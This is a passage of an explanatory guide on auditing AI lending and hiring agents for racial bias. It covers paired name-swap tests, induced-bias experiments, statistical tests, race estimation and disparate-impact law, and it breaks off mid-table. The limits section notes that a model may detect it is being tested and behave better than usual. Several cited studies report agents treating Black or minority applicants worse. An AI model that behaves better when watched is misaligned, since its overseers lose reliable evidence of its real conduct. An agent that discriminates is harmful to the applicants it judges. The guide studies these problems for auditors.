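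The researchers, who work at the Bank of England, then examined the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. The average difference between the lists for the Black-associated and white-associated versions grew through most of the model's 48 layers, then almost vanished in the last one. When the researchers strongly amplified this difference and added it to the middle layers, the model denied nearly all of the 32 applications with white-associated names that it had previously approved. Applying the difference in the opposite direction to denied applications with Black-associated names rarely produced approvals. Differences between names associated with the same race had much less effect.

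This intervention doesn't show that the model discriminates against real applicants, because nothing like it happens in ordinary use. But it shows that information about race remains inside the model and can affect decisions under other conditions. New instructions can create such conditions. The researchers ran four automated searches for instructions that would lower approvals for Black-associated names without explicitly calling for racial bias. Under the most effective instructions, the model approved 37.6% of applications with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. The other three searches produced gaps of 2 to 22 percentage points.

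These searches were designed to find problems, and an ordinary edit to a lender's instructions is much less likely to cause them. But a lender can't assume that its agent's test results under one set of instructions will hold under another, so it should repeat the paired re-runs every time the instructions change.

**SCOPED** covers what agents do before the decision. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave hiring committees of AI agents real résumés with controlled changes. Three agents screened each candidate, and three more made the final decision on those who passed. The researchers logged 311,494 candidate records, including the agents' private assessments, scores, votes and requests for further checks.

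Career gaps had little effect on who was hired. In the private assessments, however, the agents running on GPT-5.4-mini flagged gap-related cues for 94% of candidates who had a gap and 32% of those who didn't. This difference doesn't by itself show bias, because the researchers measured it by counting keywords, and an agent is bound to mention a gap more often when the résumé contains one. When two other language models judged a sample of the assessments, they found bias in only a little over half of those identified by keyword.

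The requests for further checks are more useful to a lender, since they resemble an agent's requests for documents. When a single GPT-5.4-mini agent judged British candidates, it requested checks on more than 87% of both Black and white candidates. In the committees, the rates were 35.7% for Black candidates and 30.5% for white ones. A lender that splits one agent's work among several could therefore introduce a difference that wasn't there before. The evidence for this difference is mixed, though. The request rate for Black candidates was about 17 points higher than for white candidates in software jobs, but about 6 points lower in human resources jobs.

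Zhao and colleagues also adapted the system to credit, with agents acting as a credit analyst, a risk officer and an advocate for the borrower. They ran 24,000 simulated applications in four batches, using three models and two types of loan:

| Change to the application | Effect on approval | Effect on requests for further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Income interrupted by a layoff | 0.6 to 7.9 points lower | 0.2 to 14.3 points higher |
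| Minority instead of majority identity | Gaps in both directions, up to 3.7 points | 0.01 to 3.18 points higher |

A layoff can be a legitimate reason for caution because it affects the borrower's ability to repay, but an applicant's identity can't be. In all four batches, the agents called for checks on minority applicants at least slightly more often. These are raw differences reported without significance tests, and the smallest is practically zero. The agents also only named the checks, and no applicant had to find another document, so the study can't show how many would have given up.

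The researchers used the logs to write instructions aimed at the specific problems they had found in hiring, for example that agents need job-related evidence before treating a gap as a risk. With these instructions, their combined measure of unequal treatment fell by 72.3%, while the share of candidates hired fell from 92.5% to 90.7%. A general reminder to be fair made the measure slightly worse. The result is promising, but the researchers designed both the instructions and the measure around the same problems, and they didn't test the instructions in credit.

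### Why the results point in different directions

Bowen and colleagues found that models disadvantaged Black applicants, as did Cook and Kazinnik, while Tripathy and Buckmann found no difference in decisions. In the hiring part of AgentFairBench, four tests showed a consistent difference, and in all four, names associated with white men received the lowest scores, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Morla and colleagues report that Salinas, Haim and Nyarko found that models gave the least favorable advice under names associated with Black women, and that An and colleagues found gaps in varying directions across about 361,000 résumés.

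Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different models. Developers train models to avoid discrimination, and Tripathy and Buckmann cite research in which this training overcorrected. They also found that the internal difference between names worked in opposite directions in two models. In Gemma, it was most effective at turning approvals into denials for white-associated names, while in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 it most affected decisions about Black-associated names.

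The results also depend on the task. In AgentFairBench, Llama's scores differed consistently between groups in one hiring condition but in none of the lending conditions, even though both tasks used names from the same lists. The studies also differ in how they signal race and in what they measure, which matters because a small shift in a score may never change an approval.

Some of the variety is probably chance, since one of the six groups has to come last even if the differences are only noise. The effects in AgentFairBench were small compared with re-run noise, and different groups scored lowest in two further hiring results, both just short of significance.

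A lender therefore can't use a published study to conclude that its own agent is fair, or even to predict which group the agent will disadvantage. The auditor should test for differences in both directions, because the law also protects white applicants from discrimination based on race.

### Limits of the method

People can infer more than race from a name. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what names alone suggested to them. The volunteers linked Black-associated names with lower social status in 56% of ratings, and white-associated names in none. In 95% of ratings, they took people with Hispanic-associated names to be born abroad. An agent that denies more applications under Black-associated names might therefore be reacting to class.

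The auditor can investigate this by adding white-associated names that people link with lower status. If the agent treats those names just as badly, class is probably part of the explanation. That could matter in court, because class isn't a prohibited basis. Class would still be a poor defense, because the agent would be guessing at an applicant's status from a name when the file lists the person's actual income and savings.

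A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. AgentFairBench made each decision a separate request, so the model couldn't compare the versions, but even a single file can look like a test. The names from the 2004 experiment are famous from discussions of discrimination that were probably in the model's training data, and an invented profile of a few lines doesn't look like a real application. Using real files, less famous names and the lender's normal software reduces the risk. The auditor can also re-run some unedited files and compare the results with the original decisions. If the agent's decisions are noticeably more favorable in the test, the test isn't reproducing its normal behavior.

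A finding of no bias applies only to the cue, agent version and files tested. An agent that ignores names may still react to neighborhoods. The finding also needs its margin of error. If the 110 flips had split 56 to 54, the net effect would be 0.2 points, but the 95% interval would run from about 2 points in favor of Black applicants to about 2 points against them.

A name swap can't reveal some problems. If the agent never counts delivery income, it will treat both versions of the warehouse worker's file alike, even if ignoring that income excludes far more Black applicants than white ones.

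The auditor also has to start the re-run from the application as the bus driver first submitted it, so that the agent chooses again whether to ask about his job gap. His completed file contains no letter about the gap because the agent never asked for one. If the auditor changes the name on that file and asks only for a decision, the agent may deny both versions for lack of an explanation, and the test will show no difference.

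## Statistical tests on the decisions actually made

A paired re-run shows only how the agent reacts when the auditor changes a name. To find out how much worse Black applicants fared in the year's real decisions, and whether differences in applicants' finances explain the gap, the auditor goes back to the 4,000 referred files. In those files, the agent denied 36% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants.

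### Why a gap can be significant and still pass the four-fifths rule

A significance test measures how easily chance alone could produce a gap. If race made no difference, the best estimate of everyone's denial rate would be the overall one, 1,260 of 4,000, or 31.5%. The gap between a group of 3,000 and a group of 1,000 would then vary around zero with a standard error of

√(0.315 × 0.685 × (1/3,000 + 1/1,000)) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

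Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives a z of 3.5. The usual 5% significance threshold is a z of 1.96 in either direction, and chance alone would produce a z beyond 3.5 only about four times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 2.6 to 9.4 points.

The approval ratio is the protected group's approval rate divided by the control group's, here 64% / 70% = 0.91. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so the example lender passes. The rule comes from hiring guidelines that federal agencies published in 1978, and it has never been a safe harbor in lending law. Even in hiring, a smaller difference could matter under the guidelines if it was both statistically and practically significant.

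The two measures disagree because z depends on the number of files as well as the size of the gap, while the ratio ignores the number of files:

| White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | z | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 of 3,000 | 360 of 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.91 |
| 90 of 300 | 36 of 100 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 90,000 of 300,000 | 30,600 of 100,000 | 3.6 | 0.99 |
| 2 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

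A very large lender can have a highly significant gap of 0.6 points, and a tiny one can fail the four-fifths rule because of a single applicant. The auditor needs z to decide whether the gap needs explaining, and needs the size of the gap, or the 60 extra denials, to judge how much it matters.

When most applicants are approved, the approval ratio can hide a large gap in denial rates. A lender that denies 5% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants has a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths test, although it denies Black applicants four times as often. An auditor should always report the denial rates next to the ratio.

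Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors who work on fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model*. Participants said lenders use approval ratios, differences in average scores, and marginal effects (differences in the probability of an outcome). They looked for both statistical and practical significance, but regulators had never prescribed an exact method, and firms set their own thresholds. One engineer said firms mostly tested for disparities by race and sex and had little interest in the other prohibited bases, because regulators seemed satisfied.

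None of these measures explains a gap. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low approval ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. The auditor therefore has to compare applicants whose finances are similar.

### Splitting the files by debt burden

Debt burden is the share of an applicant's income that goes to debt payments. Suppose the auditor divides the example lender's files into two bands, using the figure the agent recorded:

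| Debt burden | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 121 of 550 (22%) | 2.0 points |
| High | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 239 of 450 (53.1%) | 3.1 points |
| All files | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 6.0 points |

The gap within each band is much smaller than the overall gap, because 45% of Black applicants have a high burden, compared with 33% of white applicants. If the agent had denied Black applicants at the white rate in each band, it would have denied 110 + 225 = 335 of them. So the difference in debt burden accounts for 35 of the 60 extra denials, but not for the other 25.

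The Mantel–Haenszel test combines the bands into a single result. In each band, the auditor takes the denial rate for both groups together and works out how many Black applicants the agent would be expected to deny:

- Low burden: the agent denied 521 of 2,550 applicants, so the expected number is 550 × 521 / 2,550 = 112.4. The actual number is 121.
- High burden: the agent denied 739 of 1,450, so the expected number is 450 × 739 / 1,450 = 229.3. The actual number is 239.

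Altogether the agent denied 18.3 more Black applicants than expected. This is lower than 25 because the comparison is with everyone's denial rate, not just white applicants'. If only chance were at work, the total would have a standard deviation of 12.2, so z = 18.3 / 12.2 = 1.5. A total at least this far from zero in either direction would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

Within the debt-burden bands, the average gap is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 5.7. The data are consistent with equal treatment and also with a gap almost as large as the original one, so they do not show that debt burden explains the original gap.

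### When the agent produced the control

A more serious problem with this comparison is that the control, the factor the auditor holds constant, depends partly on the agent's own choice of which income to count. The warehouse worker's debt burden was 51.2%, 45.7% or 40.6%, depending on that choice. If the agent is less likely to count a second job for Black applicants, it moves some of them into the high band and then denies them at the usual rate for that band. Splitting applicants into bands would then make the result of discrimination look like a legitimate difference in finances.

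To check, the auditor recalculates every applicant's debt burden from the pay slips and bank statements they submitted, counting income from a second job once the applicant has held it for about 12 months, as the agent reliably did in the test files. Suppose no white applicant changes bands, but 100 Black applicants move from the high band to the low band because the agent left out income that it counted for white applicants with the same work history. The agent had denied 53 of those 100.

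| Recalculated debt burden | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 174 of 650 (26.8%) | 6.8 points |
| High | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 186 of 350 (53.1%) | 3.1 points |

For the same decisions, the Mantel–Haenszel z rises from 1.5 to 3.4, and the number of unexplained extra denials rises from 25 to 55. More than half of these denials were missed when the analysis used the agent's own figures.

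If Black applicants really did have shorter histories in their second jobs, the recalculation would have left them in the high band. The auditor would then have to ask whether the 12-month standard itself is justified, which is a question of disparate impact.

The same problem exists with human lenders. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used the debt ratios that lenders had recorded. They acknowledged that this could mask discrimination if lenders gave minority applicants less help in documenting their income. To check, they compared the incomes that recent mortgage borrowers reported in a survey with the incomes their lenders had recorded. Borrowers often reported more income than the lender had recorded, but minority borrowers were no more likely to do so than white borrowers. This is only partly reassuring, because the survey covers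 only people who got a mortgage and would miss an applicant whose lender ignored her overtime pay and turned her down.

An auditor of an agent can do better by recalculating the figures for every applicant, including those it denied. As with matching files, the controls should come from what applicants submitted, not from what the agent concluded.

Even the submitted documents can depend on the agent if it told some applicants what to send. The checklist for lenders' own reviews in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* includes whether the review is designed to detect unequal treatment in the process that improves applicants' qualifications. The auditor can treat the agent's help as an outcome and test it across every file, as with the requests for letters about job gaps.

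### Doing the same with a regression

Splitting files into bands works for one or two factors. With credit score, savings, loan size and length of employment as well, most bands would contain only a handful of applicants. Logistic regression can handle many factors at once. It estimates how each one changes the odds of denial, meaning the number of denials divided by the number of approvals. With race and the agent's recorded debt burden, the result for the example lender is:

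ln(odds of denial) = −1.39 + 0.12 × Black + 1.39 × high burden

"Black" equals 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, and "high burden" equals 1 for applicants in the high band and 0 for those in the low band. The auditor is mainly interested in the group coefficient, 0.12. Since e^0.12 is about 1.13, the odds of denial are about 13% higher for a Black applicant than for a white applicant in the same band. The denial rates differ by a smaller percentage. In the low band, the model's denial rate is 22% for Black applicants and 20% for white applicants, and in the high band it is 53% and 50%.

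The coefficient's standard error is 0.08, so z is again 1.5. Either leaving out debt burden or replacing the agent's figures with the recalculated ones raises the coefficient to 0.27. The result here depends far more on the choice of control than on the choice between a regression and a table.

**Omitted factors** can make a statistical model overstate or understate the effect of race. If white applicants have more savings and the agent rightly gives them credit for it, a model without savings will overstate the effect. If Black applicants at this lender have better records of paying rent, a model without rent history will understate it. When examiners can't add a missing factor to a model, the OCC handbook has them consider whether it is highly correlated with the prohibited basis, whether it strongly affects the outcome and whether its effect is systematic. For example, a factor that matters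 a great deal to only a few applicants of both races can't explain a gap across 1,000 files.

Letters of explanation are hard to turn into numbers. An auditor could have a language model rate each letter and use the rating as a control, but if the model underrates Black applicants' letters, the control would hide the same bias in the agent. Having people rate a sample of letters with the names removed would be better.

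**Over-control** means controlling for a factor through which the agent discriminates. If the agent marks down certain neighborhoods because of who lives there, adding neighborhood to the regression shifts the effect from the race coefficient to the neighborhood coefficients. The race coefficient may fall to zero even though the agent is redlining. The auditor should report results with and without any such factor.

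If a scoring formula never uses race, a regression that controls for every input to the formula will always over-control. Coots and colleagues note that such a regression will correctly show no direct effect of race, but the formula may still misestimate one group's risk. Race can also directly affect the decisions of an agent that reads names and addresses, so the regression is more informative for an agent than for a formula.

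### Many tests, several versions and missing files

An auditor who tests five of the agent's judgments for each of four protected groups runs 20 tests. If the agent is fair and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one will be significant at the 5% threshold. A simple remedy is to divide that threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a z of about 3.0. The overall gap has a z of 3.5, so it remains significant.

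A lender can hide a racial disparity by trying one set of controls after another until the race coefficient stops being significant. The auditor should choose the main model from the lending policy before seeing any results, and report every other model they try.

If the AI model changed during the audit period, the auditor has to test each version separately or add an interaction term, which lets the race coefficient differ between versions. In the earlier example, where the supplier replaced the model on July 1, there was no gap in the first half of the year and a 12-point gap in the second. The z for the second half alone is 4.9. Adding the version only as a control wouldn't reveal this, because the regression would still estimate a single race effect for both versions, and z would stay at 3.5.

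Controlling for the agent's version keeps differences between versions from being mistaken for unequal treatment. If a stricter version was in use when a larger share of applicants were Black, the annual figures would show a gap even if each version treated both groups alike.

The 4,000 files also leave out everyone whose application never reached the agent. Suppose the fixed rules had approved 5,000 white and 700 Black applicants and denied 1,000 white and 600 Black applicants:

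| Stage | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | 2,100 of 3,000 (70%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 0.91 |
| Whole lender | 7,100 of 9,000 (78.9%) | 1,340 of 2,300 (58.3%) | 0.74 |

The agent passes the four-fifths rule, but the lender fails it. Most of the disparity comes from the fixed rules, so an audit limited to the agent would miss it.

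Other applicants reach the agent but drop out before it decides. If 150 white and 100 Black applicants gave up while the agent was asking them for documents, counting them as not approved would widen the agent's gap from 6 to 8.5 points.

Some people never apply because an early conversation puts them off. Bhutta and colleagues looked for this by comparing the number of applications with the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders. They found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more than other borrowers. If a lender's agent also answers questions from the public, an auditor can test for this more directly by using the agent's logs to compare how often people in each group apply after asking similar questions.

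### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Mortgage lenders have to record race, but applicants may decline to give it. In the data that Bhutta and colleagues used, race was missing from about 1.2 million of 9 million applications, and lenders denied 15% of those, compared with 10% overall. For most other loans, lenders don't have this information.

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Many of the people Black and colleagues interviewed called it the industry standard, and one said a CFPB paper on the method had helped make it so. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts for where the applicant lives:

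probability of a group ∝ share of people with the surname who are in the group × share of the group's members who live in the area

In a simplified example with only two groups, 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighborhood is home to three of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 white Americans. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%.

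The auditor can then assign each applicant to the most likely group, or count an applicant who is 67% likely to be Black as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. Either approach can overstate or understate a gap in denial rates. Classification errors unrelated to the loan usually shrink it. Suppose a quarter of the applicants labeled Black are really white, and a tenth of those labeled white are really Black. If the true denial rates are 36% for Black applicants and 30% for white applicants, the measured rates would be 34.5% and 30.6%, reducing the gap from 6 percentage points to 3.9.

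Real mistakes aren't random, however. A Black applicant with a common surname in a mostly white suburb is easily misclassified as white. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* that the errors correlate with socioeconomic status and make the measured gap in approvals 43% too small. The bias was larger for traditional lenders than for fintech lenders, which lend mainly online. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded figures behind that result. On small-business loan applications from the online marketplace Lendio, the gap was 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points with estimates of race from images. Because the image-based classifications are also estimates, the true gap may not be 2.3 points.

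BISG can also make a geographic gap look like a racial one. If an agent marks down all applicants from an area with a higher share of Black residents, those applicants will have both a higher denial rate and a higher estimated chance of being Black, even if they are white. The auditor should therefore check whether the gap persists among applicants from the same area, although this comparison could hide redlining.

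### What later defaults can show

Another kind of test uses loan outcomes. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if a lender demands more of minority applicants, the ones it approves should be better borrowers. A lender might therefore point to a higher default rate among its Black borrowers as proof that it didn't discriminate.

Average default rates can't support that conclusion. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's exact risk of default and makes these decisions:

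| Risk of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 approved | 400 approved |
| 7% | None applied | 600 approved |
| 9% | 200 approved | 200 denied |
| Average default rate of those approved | 3.4% | 5.0% |

The lender openly holds Black applicants to a stricter standard, denying them at a 9% risk of default while approving white applicants at the same risk. Its Black borrowers still default more often, because fewer of them are in the safest group. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The average default rate includes many borrowers who were never close to the approval cutoff, but a lender's standard can be seen only in the riskiest applicants it accepts.

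Some lenders' own checks have a similar weakness. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution compares a model's predictions with each group's historical default rates and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't worsen the differences. A model can match those averages even when the lender applies a different standard to marginal applicants.

With an agent, the auditor can find the marginal borrowers by re-running the old files on the version of the agent that decided them. If the agent approves a file in about half of its runs, chance largely determined whether that applicant got the loan. The auditor can then compare default rates for Black and white borrowers within this set. A clearly lower rate among the Black borrowers would suggest that the agent had overestimated their risk. This comparison is difficult because the number of defaults is small. If 150 of the 640 Black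 applicants the agent approved were marginal, and 6% of those 150 defaulted within three years, the auditor would have nine defaults. The lender would also probably have replaced the agent long before the three years were up.

Coots and colleagues studied profit to avoid the problem of averages. A lender that sets each borrower's interest rate to match the risk should earn about the same return from every group, even if some groups default more. They examined 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 at a US fintech platform where software made every decision. The annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and it was 8.3% for men and 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk would justify, and women paid more.

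Error in estimating risk is a more likely cause of these results than the lender's aim of earning higher returns on riskier loans. That aim would have pushed the results the other way, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers built their own model from the same inputs, without race or sex. That model underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated those by women. Adding race and sex fixed the errors, but would have reduced approvals of Black applicants by 3 points, and the law bars lenders from using either.

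The profit test covers only people who got loans. Coots and colleagues note that it would miss a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and charged the rest a fair rate. This makes it a poor fit for the example lender's agent, whose main job is to approve or deny. Bhutta and colleagues add that tests of this kind are designed to detect lenders who give up profit out of prejudice. They can miss a lender that uses race as an accurate predictor of risk, which is also illegal.

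### What the methods found about loan officers and software

Bhutta and colleagues had unusually detailed data: nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019, with credit scores and debt ratios. They also had the recommendation of the automated underwriting system for each application. These systems come from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, and from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures them. They don't use race or neighborhood, and lenders are free to overrule them. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The gap shrank as the economists added controls:

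| Factors held constant | Black–white gap in denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1 points |
| The system's recommendation | 4.3 points |
| The recommendation, credit score, debt ratio, loan-to-value ratio, income, loan amount, co-applicant, county, month and lender | 2.0 points |

A well-known study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s, by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, found a gap of about 8 points after detailed controls. Bhutta and colleagues argue that even 2 points overstates unequal treatment today. With the same financial controls, the race-blind systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants, so the data must lack relevant factors, such as savings.

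They also compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. Strict lenders may demand more of something that the data don't include, which would explain this pattern without discrimination. But discrimination could also produce it, because a lender that denies few marginal applicants has little opportunity to discriminate among them.

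Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found less comforting evidence about human discretion in mortgage data from 2018 to 2022. Applications arrived evenly through the month, but about half of all loans closed in its last week. Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points lower in the first week than that of white applicants with similar finances and the same automated recommendation, but the difference was about zero in the last week.

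Their main explanation is that loan officers often have monthly targets. An officer who needs one more loan by the 31st has a reason to track down a missing document or fix a credit error, and Black applicants run into such problems more often. The gap narrowed more among officers who had made few loans the month before, and at lenders where weak performers tended to leave. The researchers estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late in the month account for less than half of the change, and probably closer to a quarter.

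The main weakness is that the data record when a loan closed, not when the lender approved it. If Black applicants' loans take longer to complete, more of them will close late in the month, and the approval rate early in the month will look too low even if the decisions never change. The researchers acknowledge this problem. Their tests make borrowers' preferences an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they can't fully separate a late decision from a late closing.

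The paper replaces an earlier version that attributed at least half of the unexplained gap to loan officers' subjectivity. Bhutta and colleagues had criticized the earlier version for estimating a 7-point gap without controlling for credit scores or debt ratios. The new version controls for both, and its starting gap of 2.4 points is close to the 2.0 points that Bhutta and colleagues estimated. The remaining dispute is whether the gap comes from missing financial information or from help that officers give when it suits them.

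Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) studied interest rates in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a loan, the lender carries little of the default risk, so that risk does little to justify charging a borrower more. They found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than white borrowers with equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. Disparities at fintech lenders were similar to those at other lenders on these guaranteed loans, and smaller on some FHA loans.

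Bhutta and colleagues found much smaller price differences in their own data, at 1 to 2 hundredths of a percentage point, or $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Such estimates are harder to compare because borrowers can pay more upfront for a lower rate.

The evidence on whether software reduces unequal denials is also mixed. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary of the 2019 version of the Bartlett study, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable white applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues objected that the study's denial estimates didn't control for credit scores. In their own data, the unexplained denial gap for Black applicants was 1.9 percentage points larger at fintech lenders than elsewhere. They take this as a sign that biased human judgment isn't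 the main cause of the gap, but it is also a reason not to assume that automation removes the gap.

### Applying the findings to an agent

The estimates themselves don't carry over. The 2-point gap is an average across all applications, including many that any lender would approve. An agent that handles only referred files could be equally biased and show a much larger gap, because nearly all its decisions require judgment.

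An agent may face something like the loan officers' month-end rush if a lender limits the number of steps it can take on a file or closes applications after a fixed number of days. Such limits hurt applicants whose paperwork needs another round of questions. In the survey data that Bhutta and colleagues used, Black borrowers were far more likely than white borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of delays. An auditor can re-run a sample of files with a higher step limit and see which group gains more approvals.

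The most useful idea to borrow is the race-blind recommendation. The example lender can produce its own by removing names, addresses and other obvious signs of race from all 4,000 files and running each file through the agent several times. If the agent denies 35% of Black applicants and 30% of white applicants on the edited files, the removed details account for only about one point of the six-point gap. The other five points must come from what is still in the files, such as debts, delivery income and the letters that some applicants wrote and others didn't because the agent never asked for them.

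## Disparate impact and the search for a fairer version

Suppose five points of the example lender's six-point gap remain after the auditor removes names and addresses. One likely cause is how the agent treats second jobs. Whatever the applicant's race, it doesn't reliably count income from a second job until the applicant has held the job for about 12 months. If Black applicants at this lender tend to have started their second jobs more recently, the agent will reject them more often under the same standard. This may be a disparate impact, even though it isn't disparate treatment, and a disparate impact can still make a lender liable in home lending and under some state laws.

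### The three steps

The Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc* (2015), usually called *Inclusive Communities*, sets out the three steps in HUD's 2013 regulation:

1. The person suing proves that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The lender proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
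3. The person suing can still win by proving that another practice, with a less discriminatory effect, could serve that interest.

HUD has proposed repealing the regulation. Authorities have long disagreed about who must prove the third step. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) traces the dispute to the early 1970s, when several federal courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 2013, HUD placed the burden of proof on the plaintiff so that neither side would have to prove a negative. According to the mortgage bankers, New Jersey's new rule places it on the lender.

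### Finding the specific practice

Under *Inclusive Communities*, a claim based on a statistical disparity fails unless the plaintiff can point to a policy that causes the disparity. The Court called for "robust causality" so that defendants wouldn't be liable for racial differences they didn't create and wouldn't adopt quotas to protect themselves.

A fixed rule is easy to point to. The agent's treatment of second jobs could come from its instructions, which say only "stable and likely to continue", or from the way the model reads those words. It could also come from a tool, such as one that labels delivery earnings on a bank statement as "transfers". To find out, the auditor changes one part at a time and re-runs the year's 4,000 files. Suppose these are the averages over ten runs:

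| Change | White applicants denied | Black applicants denied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Different model | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Tool labels delivery earnings correctly | 30% | 35% | 5 points |
| Instructions count second jobs after six months | 29% | 32% | 3 points |

Both models interpret the vague phrase in much the same way, so changing the model makes no difference. An explicit six-month standard halves the gap. The auditor can now name a practice, the 12-month wait, and estimate that it causes 40 of the 360 denials of Black applicants and 30 of the 900 denials of white applicants. The effects of separate changes won't always sum to their combined effect, because the parts interact.

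The lender would struggle at the second step. *Inclusive Communities* lets defendants explain what a policy is for, and condemns only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". But nobody at the example lender chose a 12-month wait, and its head of underwriting thought the standard was six months. The lender would need evidence that borrowers with six to 12 months in a second job default more often. At the third step, the six-month standard is an obvious alternative, since the lender believed it was already using that standard.

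### Whether one agent counts as a policy

About 1.5 million women tried to sue Wal-Mart as a group in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2011. Local managers had discretion over pay and promotion, and the women argued that a uniform corporate culture let bias affect the decisions of thousands of them. The Court accepted that a policy of leaving decisions to managers could be the basis of a disparate impact claim, but held that this possibility wasn't enough for the case to proceed as a class action. According to FordHarrison's *Management Update*, the women hadn't identified a common way in which managers used their discretion, and an overall disparity between men and women couldn't make up for that.

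Applicants can argue that an agent has the common way of exercising discretion that was missing at Wal-Mart. One model with one set of instructions decides all 4,000 files, and the test files show it repeatedly applying roughly the same 12-month standard. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Supreme Court Denies Certification of Nationwide Gender Discrimination Class Action Against Wal-Mart* supports this argument, noting that even a "policy of no policy" could raise a common question if managers exercised their discretion in a common way.

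Lenders can reply that "the bank uses an agent" is no more specific than "the company trusts its managers". An agent makes many different judgments, some of which change from one run to the next, and the Supreme Court warned in *Inclusive Communities* that a one-time decision may not be a policy at all. Lenders also didn't create the racial differences in how long people have held second jobs.

The applicants have the better argument about common decision-making, because re-runs can show it directly. The lenders' reply works against a complaint that cites only the six-point gap, but it is much weaker against one that singles out the 12-month wait.

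Applicants have difficulty getting that far because courts expect facts about causation early in a case, when an applicant usually has no access to the agent and can't re-run it. Even an explicit policy may not be enough. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), as summarized by Justia, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against Dallas-area apartment owners who refused housing vouchers, because it found too few facts to support robust causation. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the robust causation requirement leads courts to ignore the history of segregation when they assess such claims.

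### Changing a scoring model, and changing an agent

Developers search for a fairer scoring model by building many versions of the current one. They leave out some inputs, change the training settings or retrain on a different random sample, then compare the versions' accuracy and approval rates by group. Black and colleagues describe a search at Upstart, an online lender that had agreed to scrutiny by an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones, then tried every possible subset of its inputs. Black and colleagues consider the search a success, even though it covered only part of the development process.

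An agent has no list of inputs with weights to adjust, but the lender can change much else:

- rewrite a vague instruction, so that "stable" income means six months of deposits
- hide fields that a judgment doesn't need, such as the applicant's name
- define acceptable evidence, for example by accepting a signed letter for any job gap under six months
- require the same questions of everyone, which would have given the bus driver a chance to explain his gap
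- remove the discretion, by having a fixed rule count the income and leaving the agent only to find the dates

A fixed rule is the easiest of these changes to audit, but it gives up the flexibility the lender wanted from an agent. The rule would reject five months of delivery income from someone who had spent the previous ten years driving for another company. Any of the changes could also backfire, so the lender has to measure the effect of each one. For example, asking everyone for a letter could widen the gap if Black applicants are more likely to give up when the agent asks for another document.

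### Comparing three versions

Suppose the example lender runs three versions of its agent once each on 400 recent referred files, 300 from white applicants and 100 from Black applicants:

| Version | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval ratio | Default rate | Re-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current instructions | 210 | 64 | 0.91 | 4.0% | 10% |
| B: second jobs count after six months | 210 | 67 | 0.96 | 4.1% | 5% |
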